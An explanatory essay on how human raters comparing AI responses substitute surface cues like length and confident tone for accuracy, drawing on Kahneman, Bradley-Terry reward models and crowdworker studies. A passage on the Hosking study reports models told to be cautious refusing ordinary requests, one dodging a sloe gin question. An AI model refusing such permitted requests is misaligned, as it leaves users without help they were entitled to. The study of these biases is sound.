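# Attribute substitution by human raters comparing AI responses that are hard to judge

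## What raters are asked, and what attribute substitution means

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgments of quality. A rater, who may be a crowdworker, a specialist or a volunteer user, reads two responses to the same prompt (a preference pair) and says which is better. Some pairs are easy to judge, but in others the important difference is in the content and takes work to find, while differences in length, layout and tone are obvious. Raters may then do what psychologists call attribute substitution, which means answering a hard question with the answer to an easier, related one, usually without noticing.

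In an invented example, a user asks how much they will have after 20 years if they put $200 a month into an account that earns 5% a year. One of the two responses is two sentences long. It gives a figure of about $82,000 and adds that this assumes monthly compounding and a constant rate. The other fills the screen with headings, numbered steps and a closing paragraph on the power of compound interest, and it states without qualification that the user will have $130,207.

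The long response is wrong by about $48,000. It treats all the deposits as if the saver had made them on the first day, so even the final month's $200 earns twenty years of interest. A rater who works the sum in a spreadsheet will find the mistake in a few minutes, but one who only reads the two responses may well miss it, because the steps look like arithmetic and use a real formula meant for a different problem. Length, headings and a confident tone are surface cues, properties a reader can see without checking the content. If they lead the rater to pick the long response, that choice is a cue-driven error.

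### What becomes of the choice

To make use of such choices, the developer first fits a reward model, a separate AI model that reads a response and gives it a score. Human raters are slow and few, and the reward model stands in for them: as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, it scores AI outputs on a scale that crowdsourced labour cannot match. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

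P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose seven raters in ten pick the long but wrong savings answer, and nothing else affects the scores. The best fit then scores the wrong answer ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, above the right one. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, so a choice made by checking the sum counts the same as one made because the rater liked the headings.

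Developers differ in how closely they define "better" for their raters. In a 2022 paper quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses these ratings.) DeepMind's researchers gave narrower instructions that year, asking raters to look for breaches of particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

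The companies also chose their raters differently. Anthropic banned a few people who did very poor work but otherwise did not filter for agreement. OpenAI picked raters for GPT-3 who agreed with one another at a high rate, 76% according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. High agreement is only partly reassuring, because raters would agree about the savings pair whether they all checked the sum or all went by length.

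The wording of the task also matters because attribute substitution requires a question that the rater was supposed to answer. If the instructions ask for the more accurate response, picking the $130,207 response is plainly a mistake. But if raters may interpret "helpful" for themselves, someone who picks the longer response may simply value thoroughness, which makes it much harder to say that they substituted one question for another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many ratings do not express a settled preference.

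### Kahneman and Frederick's account

The idea of attribute substitution grew out of work on errors in intuitive judgment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began around 1970. Their best-known article, from 1974, described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, for judging uncertain events, but did not define heuristics in general. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, defined them in terms of attribute substitution, and Kahneman (2002) restated the definition in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. In attribute substitution, a person sets out to assess a target attribute of an object but instead assesses a related heuristic attribute that comes to mind more readily. For example, people who have to estimate how many long-distance couples separate in their first year may instead judge how easily they can think of couples who did.

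Attribute substitution happens only when the target attribute is hard to access. Kahneman defines accessibility as the ease with which a mental content comes to mind, and illustrates it with a picture of a tower of blocks. Viewers have an immediate impression of the tower's height, but not of the area the blocks would cover if laid flat. To find that, they have to estimate the area of one block and multiply by the number of blocks. Similarly, raters have no immediate impression of whether a twenty-year savings figure is correct and have to work it out.

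Substitution also requires a heuristic attribute, a property related to the target that comes to mind with little effort. Kahneman lists properties that people register automatically, which he and Tversky called natural assessments. They include size, similarity, surprisingness, whether a thing feels good or bad, and how easily the mind processes it. The list comes from general psychology and does not mention AI responses, but the length of an answer and the smoothness of its prose would plausibly fall under it. Because the heuristic attribute must be related to the target, a rater who clicks on the left-hand response out of habit is not substituting, since position has no bearing on quality. Kahneman also excludes anchoring, one of the three heuristics he and Tversky described in 1974, in which a number seen beforehand shifts an estimate towards it.

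The remaining condition is that reflective thinking does not reject the answer. Kahneman, following other psychologists, distinguishes System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate and monitors what System 1 produces. He thinks the monitoring is lax. He illustrates this with a puzzle by Shane Frederick: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Of 93 Princeton students, 47 got it wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan, although checking takes only a few seconds. Time pressure or doing a second task at the same time makes the monitoring worse.

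Attribute substitution can occur even when the heuristic attribute is a good guide. Kahneman compares it to judging how far away a mountain is. Blurred outlines usually do mean greater distance, and people who rely on blur go wrong mainly on unusually clear or hazy days. They know the weather and could allow for it, but most often they don't. Similarly, a longer answer is often more complete, so a rater who relies on length may do well over many pairs but fail on the savings question.

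### Tom W. and the dating question

A test of this account has to show that people asked the hard question answer the easy one instead. Kahneman and Tversky ran such a test in 1973 with a fictitious graduate student called Tom W. Their sketch described him as intelligent, orderly and rather dull, with a fondness for corny puns and little feeling for other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated the share of students in each field. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be specialising in each. The researchers told this group that the sketch dated from his time in high school and was based on personality tests of dubious validity.

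The researchers had written the sketch to resemble students in the smaller fields, and the correlation between resemblance and estimated field size was −.65. Anyone who discounted the sketch, as the warning gave them reason to, should have ranked the fields by size, which would have tended to put the fields with the least resemblance first. But the average likelihood ranking almost exactly matched the average resemblance ranking, with a correlation of .97.

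A companion study described Linda, a former philosophy student with a record of activism. One group ranked outcomes for her by probability and another ranked them by resemblance, and the two sets of rankings had a correlation of .99. In the probability group, 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although the first cannot be more probable than the second. In the resemblance group, for whom that order is reasonable, 85% did the same.

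The strength of these experiments is that separate groups judged the two attributes, so nobody was just staying consistent with their own earlier answer. However, the correlations are between group averages, and the one for Tom W. was calculated across nine fields. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so .97 does not measure how closely each student followed resemblance.

Participants may also have taken "likely" to mean something close to "typical". Kahneman accepts that kind of reading in some cases. When people judge a basketball team's chance of winning by its relative strength (another correlation of .99), they may just be interpreting the question sensibly. But he finds it implausible that graduate students' concept of probability coincides with similarity. His reply works because probability has a fixed meaning that the participants had studied, but "better response" often has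 no fixed meaning.

Kahneman's other main example has held up less well. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, gave a questionnaire to 180 students at the University of Illinois, 60 in each of three conditions. The students rated their happiness with life in general on an 11-point scale and reported how many times a month they normally went on a date. When the general question came first, the two answers were practically unrelated (r = −.12). When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to .66. Kahneman's explanation is that the dating question stirs up a feeling about students' love lives, and this lingering feeling becomes their answer to the much harder question about life as a whole.

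In the remaining condition, a short introduction presented the two questions as parts of one topic, and the correlation fell back to .15 even though dating still came first. Strack and colleagues attribute this to a rule of conversation that people avoid repeating what they have just told the questioner, so they leave dating out of the second answer. A version that asked about happiness with dating, on the same scale as the general question, showed a weaker form of the same pattern, with correlations of .16, .55 and .26. So people can leave a thought out of a judgment even when it is fresh in their minds, if they see a reason to.

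Larger studies have since cast doubt on the order effect. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated a 1991 experiment closely related to the dating study, in which 100 people rated their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life. The two ratings originally correlated at .67 when the relationship question came first and .32 when it came second. Among the 7,460 participants in the replication, the correlations were .38 and .44, a small difference in the opposite direction.

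Replication Index's *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a somewhat polemical blog post, reanalyzes a 2005 meta-analysis of question-order studies. After a correction for publication bias, the average effect is near zero, and the effects reported by Strack and Schwarz are far larger than the rest. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*, which uses repeated ratings within single interviews, also reports only small effects of whatever the interview had brought to mind.

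*Many Labs 2* did not use the question about how often people go on dates, so it is not a direct repeat of the study Kahneman cites. Still, .66 looks like a large overestimate, and that study is poor support for his conclusion that people often make substitutions on the spot from whatever they happen to have been thinking about. The Tom W. result does not depend on that study, and the argument about raters mostly does not either, because length and tone are properties of the responses and can come to mind without an earlier question.

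### A cue that colours the reading

Raters have whole responses to read, and many do read them, whereas the people who judged Tom W. had only a few lines. The closest laboratory parallel is therefore an experiment on persuasion, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*. Students read a description of a new telephone answering machine, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine they would trust on the subject, or to the discount store Kmart. The description made a strong case for the machine, a weak one, or an ambiguous one that pointed both ways. Some students believed their opinion would have a large influence on a decision about selling the machine, while others believed it would have little.

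Students who thought the task unimportant relied on the source alone, whatever the description contained. Students who thought it important attended to the content, and when the content was clear and contradicted the source, it determined their opinion. When the description was ambiguous, the source still influenced these students, even though they were reading carefully. It affected their opinion both directly and through their thoughts about the description, which were more favourable when the source was credible.

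This process differs somewhat from the one Kahneman and Frederick describe, because the students worked on the hard question instead of skipping it, and the cue biased their work. If the same happens with preference pairs, a conscientious rater could read the long savings answer line by line and still accept the faulty step, because the headings and firm tone had made them trust the answer. Paying raters to read more slowly would not obviously help with that.

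The parallel has limits. Each student judged a single message rather than comparing two, and a source label is a different kind of cue from length or tone. An ambiguous message also differs from one with an error, where checking can establish the right answer.

### Too vague to test?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that the explanations in this line of research are labels more than theories. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he complained that terms such as "representativeness" don't specify what triggers the process or how it works, so a researcher can fit them to nearly any result after the fact. He had also pointed out in 1991 that some of the famous errors disappear when experimenters put the problem differently, for instance in terms of frequencies.

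Kahneman answers the point about disappearing errors by arguing that people override an intuitive answer when a rule they accept comes to mind in time, and that psychologists independently know a good deal about what brings rules to mind. For example, people reason more statistically when a sampling procedure is mentioned or when they are told to think like statisticians. He concedes more on vagueness. He grants that the early work had no general definition of a heuristic, and he offers attribute substitution as one. He thinks the omission did no harm, because each of the three heuristics then under study was adequately defined. But he also writes that there is no finite list of heuristic attributes and that no general theory of accessibility is in prospect.

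Gigerenzer's complaint therefore still has some force, and it applies fully to AI ratings. Two responses differ in dozens of visible ways, so an analyst who looks through finished ratings will always find some feature that the winners share, and can then claim that raters substituted it for quality. This explanation is testable only when a researcher names the cue beforehand and varies it while the content stays the same, or, as with Tom W., has one group judge the cue and another judge the target. The researcher must also make formal predictions about when the cue should matter more and when less.

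Another objection is to the claim that people do not notice the substitution. The usual explanation of the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem is that people drop the words "more than" and solve the problem as if the bat simply cost $1. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, 2013) compared this problem with a control version that had the same structure but stated one of the prices outright, so that the same subtraction gave the correct answer. People who answered 10 cents were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control problem, which suggests that they had some awareness of the substitution.

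That is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's statement that people who notice the discrepancy either modify their judgment or abandon it. The people in this experiment seem to have sensed that something was wrong and answered 10 cents anyway. A defender of the account can reply that being less confident doesn't amount to knowing which question one has answered, and that the monitoring still failed to stop the wrong answer. This seems right, but "without noticing" then has to be weakened to something like "without noticing enough to stop".

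Raters may not feel the same unease. Everyone who tries the bat-and-ball problem knows the arithmetic that exposes the mistake. But many raters could not say offhand how to value a stream of monthly deposits, so the long savings answer doesn't conflict with anything they know. Kahneman suspected that people have even less reason to doubt themselves in cases like Tom W. than in the bat-and-ball problem, because the substitute judgment is relevant to the task and people make it with high confidence.

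There seems to be no established use of "attribute substitution" for people who compare AI responses, although an isolated use may exist. The closest work is *Cascading Biases* (2022), which applies other ideas from the same tradition to crowdworkers who were writing reading-comprehension questions, not comparing responses. These ideas are satisficing, or settling for what is good enough, and Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics of availability and representativeness. The study looks for signs of them in the workers' output by checking, for example, whether the correct answer to a question is in the first or last sentence of the passage, or whether the worker copied the passage word for word.

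## Why surface cues decide the hard pairs: three explanations

A rater who prefers the long savings answer may have swapped one question for another, but there are two other possible explanations. The rater may give length the same small weight on every pair, so that it changes the outcome only when the content doesn't decide it. Or they may know that longer answers are usually better, and sensibly rely on length when they can't assess the content. All three explanations predict that surface cues will mislead raters most on pairs that are hard to judge, but they differ on how often raters will go wrong and on what would help.

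### Near ties and hidden differences

A pair may be hard to judge because the two responses are almost equally good. Choosing the worse one then does little harm, since a model trained towards it gives answers that are nearly as good. A pair may also be hard because one response is much better in a way that raters can only see by checking. The savings pair is an example, and a mistake there does much more harm because it rewards a badly wrong answer.

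Finished ratings rarely show which problem the rater faced, though ties may be one sign. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two AI models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs of models and 21.1% among pairs that users found hard to separate. So users declare more ties when two models are closely matched, but a user who misses a hidden error may also declare a tie.

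The strength of a preference is also ambiguous, because a strong preference may reflect a larger difference in content or just one that is easier to see. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audits HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which raters also say how much better the winner is. It tests whether strong preferences from some raters predict agreement from a held-out rater. The results support using the strength labels but do not distinguish between the two explanations.

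In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it may also remove comparisons where a rater half noticed a hidden difference and keep ones where a confident rater picked the wrong response.

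### A fixed weight on the cue

The simplest explanation adds one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing the better response = w_c × content gap + w_s × cue difference

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds convert to percentages the same way score differences do in the Bradley-Terry formula. The cue difference is +1 if the surface cue favours the better response and −1 if it favours the worse one. The weights w_c and w_s measure how strongly the content and the cue influence the rater's choice.

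Suppose, for illustration, that w_c is 1, w_s is 0.5, and the worse response is longer. If the content gap is 3, the log-odds are 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the rater errs 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% without the length cue. If the gap is only 0.2, the log-odds are 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the error rate is 57%, compared with 45% without the cue. Length therefore adds about 3 percentage points of error on the clear pair and 12 on the near tie, so errors can be concentrated on hard pairs even when raters weigh length the same way on every pair.

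The same weights can produce errors when the rater misses most of a difference in quality. The savings answers may differ by 3 in quality, but if the rater notices only 0.2 of that, the error rate is again 57%. Choosing the worse answer then loses fifteen times as much quality as it does on the near tie.

A fixed preference for length could be enough to produce this pattern in AI models that act as judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, examined pairs that human annotators had called ties but on which the AI judge had picked a winner. The judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the content of those pairs really was equal, a constant weight of about 0.8 on length would account for the overall figure. A strong preference for length among ties is therefore weak evidence of substitution, although this result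 doesn't establish how human raters behave.

### Weights that shift

If raters substitute, the weights themselves change on hard pairs. They ask which response looks more thorough instead of which is better, so content counts for less and length for more. Suppose that on the pair with a gap of 0.2, w_c falls to 0.2 and w_s rises to 1.5. The log-odds are then 0.04 − 1.5 = −1.46, and the rater picks the worse response 81% of the time.

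Attribute substitution differs from the other two explanations because it involves a rise in the weight raters give to length. A rater who learns nothing from the content, but still gives length its usual weight of 0.5, errs 62% of the time when length points to the worse response, so failing to see the difference can't push the error rate above 62%. Carelessness can't either, because a rater who clicks more randomly gives less weight to both content and length, which moves the error rate towards 50%. The error rate can reach 81% only if length counts for more than it does on easy pairs.

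A researcher can use this ceiling only after measuring the same cue's weight for the same raters on easy pairs. Kahneman and Frederick do not specify how large the shift should be or how hard a pair must be before it happens. A small shift would be difficult to distinguish from a fixed weight that the researcher had slightly underestimated.

### More votes can make it worse

An obvious remedy is to have several people rate each pair and go with the majority. If each rater errs with probability e and they judge independently, the chance that at least three out of five err is

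10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

The terms give the probabilities of exactly three, four and five wrong votes. On the clear pair, a single rater with fixed weights errs 7.6% of the time, and a majority of five errs about 0.4% of the time. On the hard pair, voting raises the error rate from 57% to about 64% with fixed weights, and from 81% to about 95% with substitution. Even with fixed weights, a panel of 101 raters would get the hard pair wrong about 93% of the time.

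This is the unfavourable case of the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority verdicts. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024) proves a version for voters of unequal ability, in which the majority converges on the correct answer as the group grows, provided that voters lean strongly enough towards it. When a cue misleads most voters, the majority converges on the wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters distressed by their work. It shows mathematically that a bias from shared working conditions can survive averaging, though its numbers are also illustrative.

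Agreement between raters would not reveal the problem. Two raters who are each wrong on 57% of such pairs agree on about 51% of them, while two who are each wrong on 81% agree on about 69%. Selecting raters for high agreement could therefore end up favouring those who substitute. OpenAI selected raters this way for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings.

The makeup of a small panel can also affect the label. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority verdicts by panels of five on whether content was harmful, using ratings from 0 to 100 with a cut-off at 50. Panels drawn only from the more self-consistent annotators reversed the verdict based on all annotators for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent ones reversed it for 11. The annotators rated single items, not pairs, but the results suggest that five votes can produce an unreliable label even without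 a misleading cue.

### A rater who draws a sensible inference

Relying on length can be reasonable. If longer responses are usually better, a rater who can't tell which savings answer is right has some reason to guess the longer one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives how much it is rational to rely on length.

Let g be the amount by which the short response is better than the long one, so that g is negative when the long one is better. From experience, the rater expects g to be around m, and τ² is the variance of g around that expectation. Reading the two responses gives an impression y, which equals g plus random error with variance σ². If both distributions are normal, the probability of each possible value of g is proportional to

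exp(−(g − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(y − g)² / 2σ²)

The result is also a normal distribution, so its mean lies at its peak. At the peak, (g − m)/τ² = (y − g)/σ², and solving for g gives

best estimate of g = (τ²y + σ²m) / (τ² + σ²)

The estimate is a weighted average of what the rater read and what they expected. The noisier the reading, the more the expectation counts. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* uses the same rule to predict how people combine sight and the sense of balance when judging how far they have moved.

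Suppose that long responses are better by 1 point on average, so m is −1, and that τ² is 1. The rater reads both savings answers and gets the impression that the short one is better by 2 points. If they know the subject well and σ² is 0.25, their best estimate is (2 − 0.25)/1.25 = 1.4, and they choose the short answer. If they know little about it and σ² is 4, they have good reason to distrust the same impression. Their best estimate is then (2 − 4)/5 = −0.4, and they choose the long answer.

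This rater can make as many errors as one who substitutes. With σ² at 4, they choose the short answer only if it seems more than 4 points better. If it is really 3 points better, it passes that threshold only 31% of the time, so they err on 69% of such pairs. With σ² at 0.25, they would almost never err on these pairs. If their beliefs about length are accurate, no other way of using the same information would produce fewer errors overall. Like the person who judges a mountain's distance by its blurred outline, they err on the exceptions, which here are pairs where the short answer is better.

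In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges marked answers against a list of criteria. Within a single question, the median rank correlation between an answer's length and its score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, because answers that covered more of the criteria were both longer and better. But the answers came from two families of AI model with different writing styles, and the difference in length between the families didn't correspond to a difference in quality. One family's answers averaged about 230 characters and scored 0.875 on average, while the other's averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.868. A rater who had learned to trust length where it was a fair guide to completeness could go on trusting it when comparing answers in different styles.

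People adjust to noise in roughly this way when they use their senses. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, participants judged depth partly from disparity, the slight difference between what the two eyes see. When the experimenters made disparity noisier, participants immediately gave it less weight relative to the other cue. Judging an essay is a very different task, and the adjustment may be cruder there. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) models people who exaggerate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence. With its example parameters, they treat a signal of strength 0.1 as 0.15 and one of strength 3 as 2. A rater like this would be right to use length but would give it too much weight whenever it was only weakly informative.

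Substitution is also harder to distinguish from Bayesian reasoning than it looks. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* treats mental shortcuts as the limit of Bayesian reasoning with very strong expectations, and stresses that a Bayesian reduces the weight of a cue but never discards it. This suggests that raters who ignore content completely are substituting. However, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that when people are sufficiently unsure how reliable their evidence is, the best policy is to stop adding more of it. If so, a rater who stops reading after noticing the length might be acting sensibly.

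### How to tell them apart

The most direct test varies the content gap and the cue independently and checks whether the cue's effect grows as the content becomes harder to judge. Researchers have to measure the effect in log-odds, because a cue with a fixed weight can add more error on one pair than on another. In the example with fixed weights, length added 3 points of error on one pair and 12 on the other, but the shift in log-odds was 0.5 both times. An increase in log-odds would count against fixed weights, but it would not distinguish substitution from sensible inference, since both predict it.

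A 2004 experiment by Kruger and colleagues on judging by effort shows such an increase. Participants rated images of medieval armour after reading that the blacksmith had spent either 110 hours or 15 hours on the piece. They gave higher ratings when they believed it had taken longer, and the difference was bigger when the image was blurry. The evidence for this effort cue is uneven. FORRT, an open-science group that catalogues replications, records one with mixed results in *The effort heuristic*, but it covered the experiments with a poem and with paintings, not the one with armour. The answering-machine experiment in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* found a similar pattern among careful readers, who were swayed by the source only when the description was ambiguous. In both experiments, a sensible person might also have relied more on the cue when the material was unclear.

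To separate substitution from sensible inference, researchers can make the cue uninformative and tell raters that it is. *Judging the Judges* (2026) took the first of these steps with AI judges. It padded some responses with filler, which made them no better, and cut others short, which made them worse. A judge that goes only by length should prefer the padded version to the original and the original to the shortened one. A judge of quality should prefer the original in both cases or call the first a tie. Claude came closest to judging quality: it slightly disfavoured the padding and picked the complete response 96% of the time. With human raters, telling them about the cue matters just as much as making it uninformative, because someone who has learned that length goes with quality will reasonably keep using it until they find out that it no longer does.

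| Explanation | Weight of length on hard pairs | After raters learn that length is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Same as on easy pairs | Little change |
| Substitution | Higher than on easy pairs | Stays high unless raters catch themselves |
| Sensible inference | Higher than on easy pairs | Falls towards zero |

Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, ran a similar test on the effort cue. They led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and this changed what participants inferred from an artist's effort accordingly. The result favours the sensible-inference explanation, at least for a cue whose meaning people can easily reconsider.

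Evidence from gambling, however, fits substitution better than sensible inference. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) had American football fans wager over $20,000 during a season. They bet against point spreads, which require the favourite to win by a certain margin, and the spreads used in the study put favourites at a disadvantage. The fans still picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and the bias grew over the season. They seem to have answered "who will win?" instead of "who will win by enough?". When they had to estimate the difference in points, their predictions were unbiased, so rewording the question helped even though a warning had not.

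Warning raters about length is still an imperfect test, because Kahneman also expects people to override an intuition when the right rule comes to mind in time. If the warning worked, it could have changed what raters believed about length or prompted them to stop and check.

The effects of incentives are even harder to interpret. The economist Benjamin Enke and his co-authors gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi four kinds of problem that commonly produce biased answers, including puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Students with more than a month's income at stake took 40% longer to respond but performed little or no better. This counts against the idea that people take shortcuts only to save effort. It does not rule out sensible inference, because a rater who can't check the savings sum would also do no better by trying harder. A fairer test would offer the money to raters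 who had a spreadsheet and knew how to use it.

Even a clear bias that survives all this might not come from a shortcut. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) found that random errors in memory can explain systematic biases in people's estimates of simple probabilities, even though the underlying reasoning is sound. Combining the estimates so that the noise cancelled out made the biases disappear. The paper concludes that "biases do not imply heuristics". Preference ratings are not probability estimates, but they call for the same caution, and the comparison with the 62% ceiling is one way to apply it.

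### Correcting the ratings during training

A developer might hope to correct biased ratings without knowing which explanation is right. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a way to do this. They start from a common variant of the Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies the score difference by a "rationality" parameter, β:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

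When β is 0 the rater is flipping a coin, and when it is large they nearly always choose the response with the higher score. Developers usually give every rating the same β. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, had already proposed taking the unreliability of raters into account, and Horter and colleagues describe that work as adjusting β to the difficulty of the comparison. Their own method sets β separately for each choice. An AI model estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

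β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β changes around it. In their larger experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A choice with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β of about 0.998 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.6 gets about 0.002 and hardly counts.

They tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions about biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000. They paired each question's correct answer with a typical biased answer. The researchers assigned the preference labels themselves rather than collecting them from human raters, usually with three labels favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

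On the larger set, the language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. With the same β for every label, accuracy fell to about 1.7%. On the smaller set, accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 9–10% when every label had the same β, although only 21 questions were available for testing. The advantage persisted when the researchers changed the proportion of biased labels. With five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 1.8% for the standard method.

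Changing β for everyone does not help. If three labels in four favour the biased answer and all four have the same β, the best fit puts that answer ahead by ln(3)/β points, so lowering β only widens its lead. Lowering β on every label for a treacherous question fails for the same reason. When Horter and colleagues tried this on the smaller set, accuracy was 9.4%, compared with 54.6% when β depended only on the answer chosen. Trusting raters less on hard pairs would therefore fail wherever most of the raters are wrong.

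The formula also cannot represent a rater who is systematically misled. If β is positive, the better response has more than a 50% chance of winning, so no positive value of β can describe someone who picks the worse one 81% of the time. The method works around this by giving almost no weight to choices it classes as biased, which requires an AI model that can detect them. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the standard method for the 21 types of bias that the model detected most reliably, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. To help with the savings pair, the model would probably have to detect that the sum was wrong.

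None of this distinguishes between the three explanations. The researchers chose the ratio of labels, which did not depend on the size of the content gap, and they did not vary length or any other surface cue. Raters with fixed weights, raters who substitute and raters who draw sensible inferences could all have produced a three-to-one majority for the wrong answer. Distinguishing between the explanations requires experiments with human raters, using pairs in which someone has independently established which response is better.

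## Confident tone and planted errors: crowdworkers checked against experts

Two experiments from 2023 compared what crowdworkers noticed in AI responses with what more careful readers found. In one, the researchers varied the tone of the responses and then checked the facts themselves. In the other, the researchers planted errors, so they knew in advance which answers were worse. Both used language models now long out of date, so the error rates don't describe current models, but the experiments are still useful as evidence about the raters.

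### Assertive text and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) suspected that raters take shortcuts, relying more on qualities that are easy to see, such as fluency, than on those that take effort to check, such as accuracy. They expected a confident tone to be one of the easily seen qualities that influence raters, so they set out to vary it.

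Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Four hidden instructions varied the style. One was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. The other two were to use simple words, as if for a child, and to use the technical language of an expert. Including a baseline with no style instruction, the models produced 1,500 outputs.

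Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the outputs. The first scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The second looked for seven kinds of error, including false statements, and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The third rated how assertive and complex the text was, and their ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked. The crowdworkers saw two outputs at a time but scored each separately, so the experiment measured ratings rather than choices between pairs.

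If crowdworkers report fewer errors in assertive text, the text may simply contain fewer. To find out, the researchers annotated 300 outputs for each kind of error themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out outputs that refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Most the crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
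| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive tone | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers'. The result is a maximum because some errors the crowdworkers reported were probably false alarms. Crowdworkers reported factual errors about three times as often in cautious text as in assertive text, but the researchers found them half as often in the cautious text. Complex language made much less difference.

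The same pattern appeared with errors that can be checked without an outside source, where the response misrepresents the request, for instance by changing a fact from the article it summarises. Crowdworkers reported such errors in 8.5% of cautious outputs and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% of cautious outputs and 19.3% of assertive ones. So crowdworkers' reluctance to look things up can't fully explain the pattern.

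Still, the crowdworkers can't have checked very much. They earned 60p per pair, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error each. In that time they could read both and perhaps look up a fact or two.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers knew what they expected to find and may have searched the assertive text harder for errors. They concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The numbers are also small, since the percentages correspond to factual errors in about 6 of 48 cautious outputs and 14 of 57 assertive ones. The true error rates could therefore be closer than they appear. But even equal rates would not explain why crowdworkers reported three times as many errors in the cautious text.

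The cautious instruction also changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% at baseline. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given this instruction replied that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. A crowdworker might mark such an answer as incorrect just because it is unhelpful.

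The researchers' method of combining ratings may exaggerate the effect. In an earlier experiment they took the most common verdict among several crowdworkers, and they describe the later set-up as similar. If individuals each caught 30% of errors independently, a panel of four would catch about 22%, counting ties as half. If they each caught 18%, the panel would catch about 9%. Individual crowdworkers may therefore have noticed more errors than the table shows, because majority voting can discard correct verdicts.

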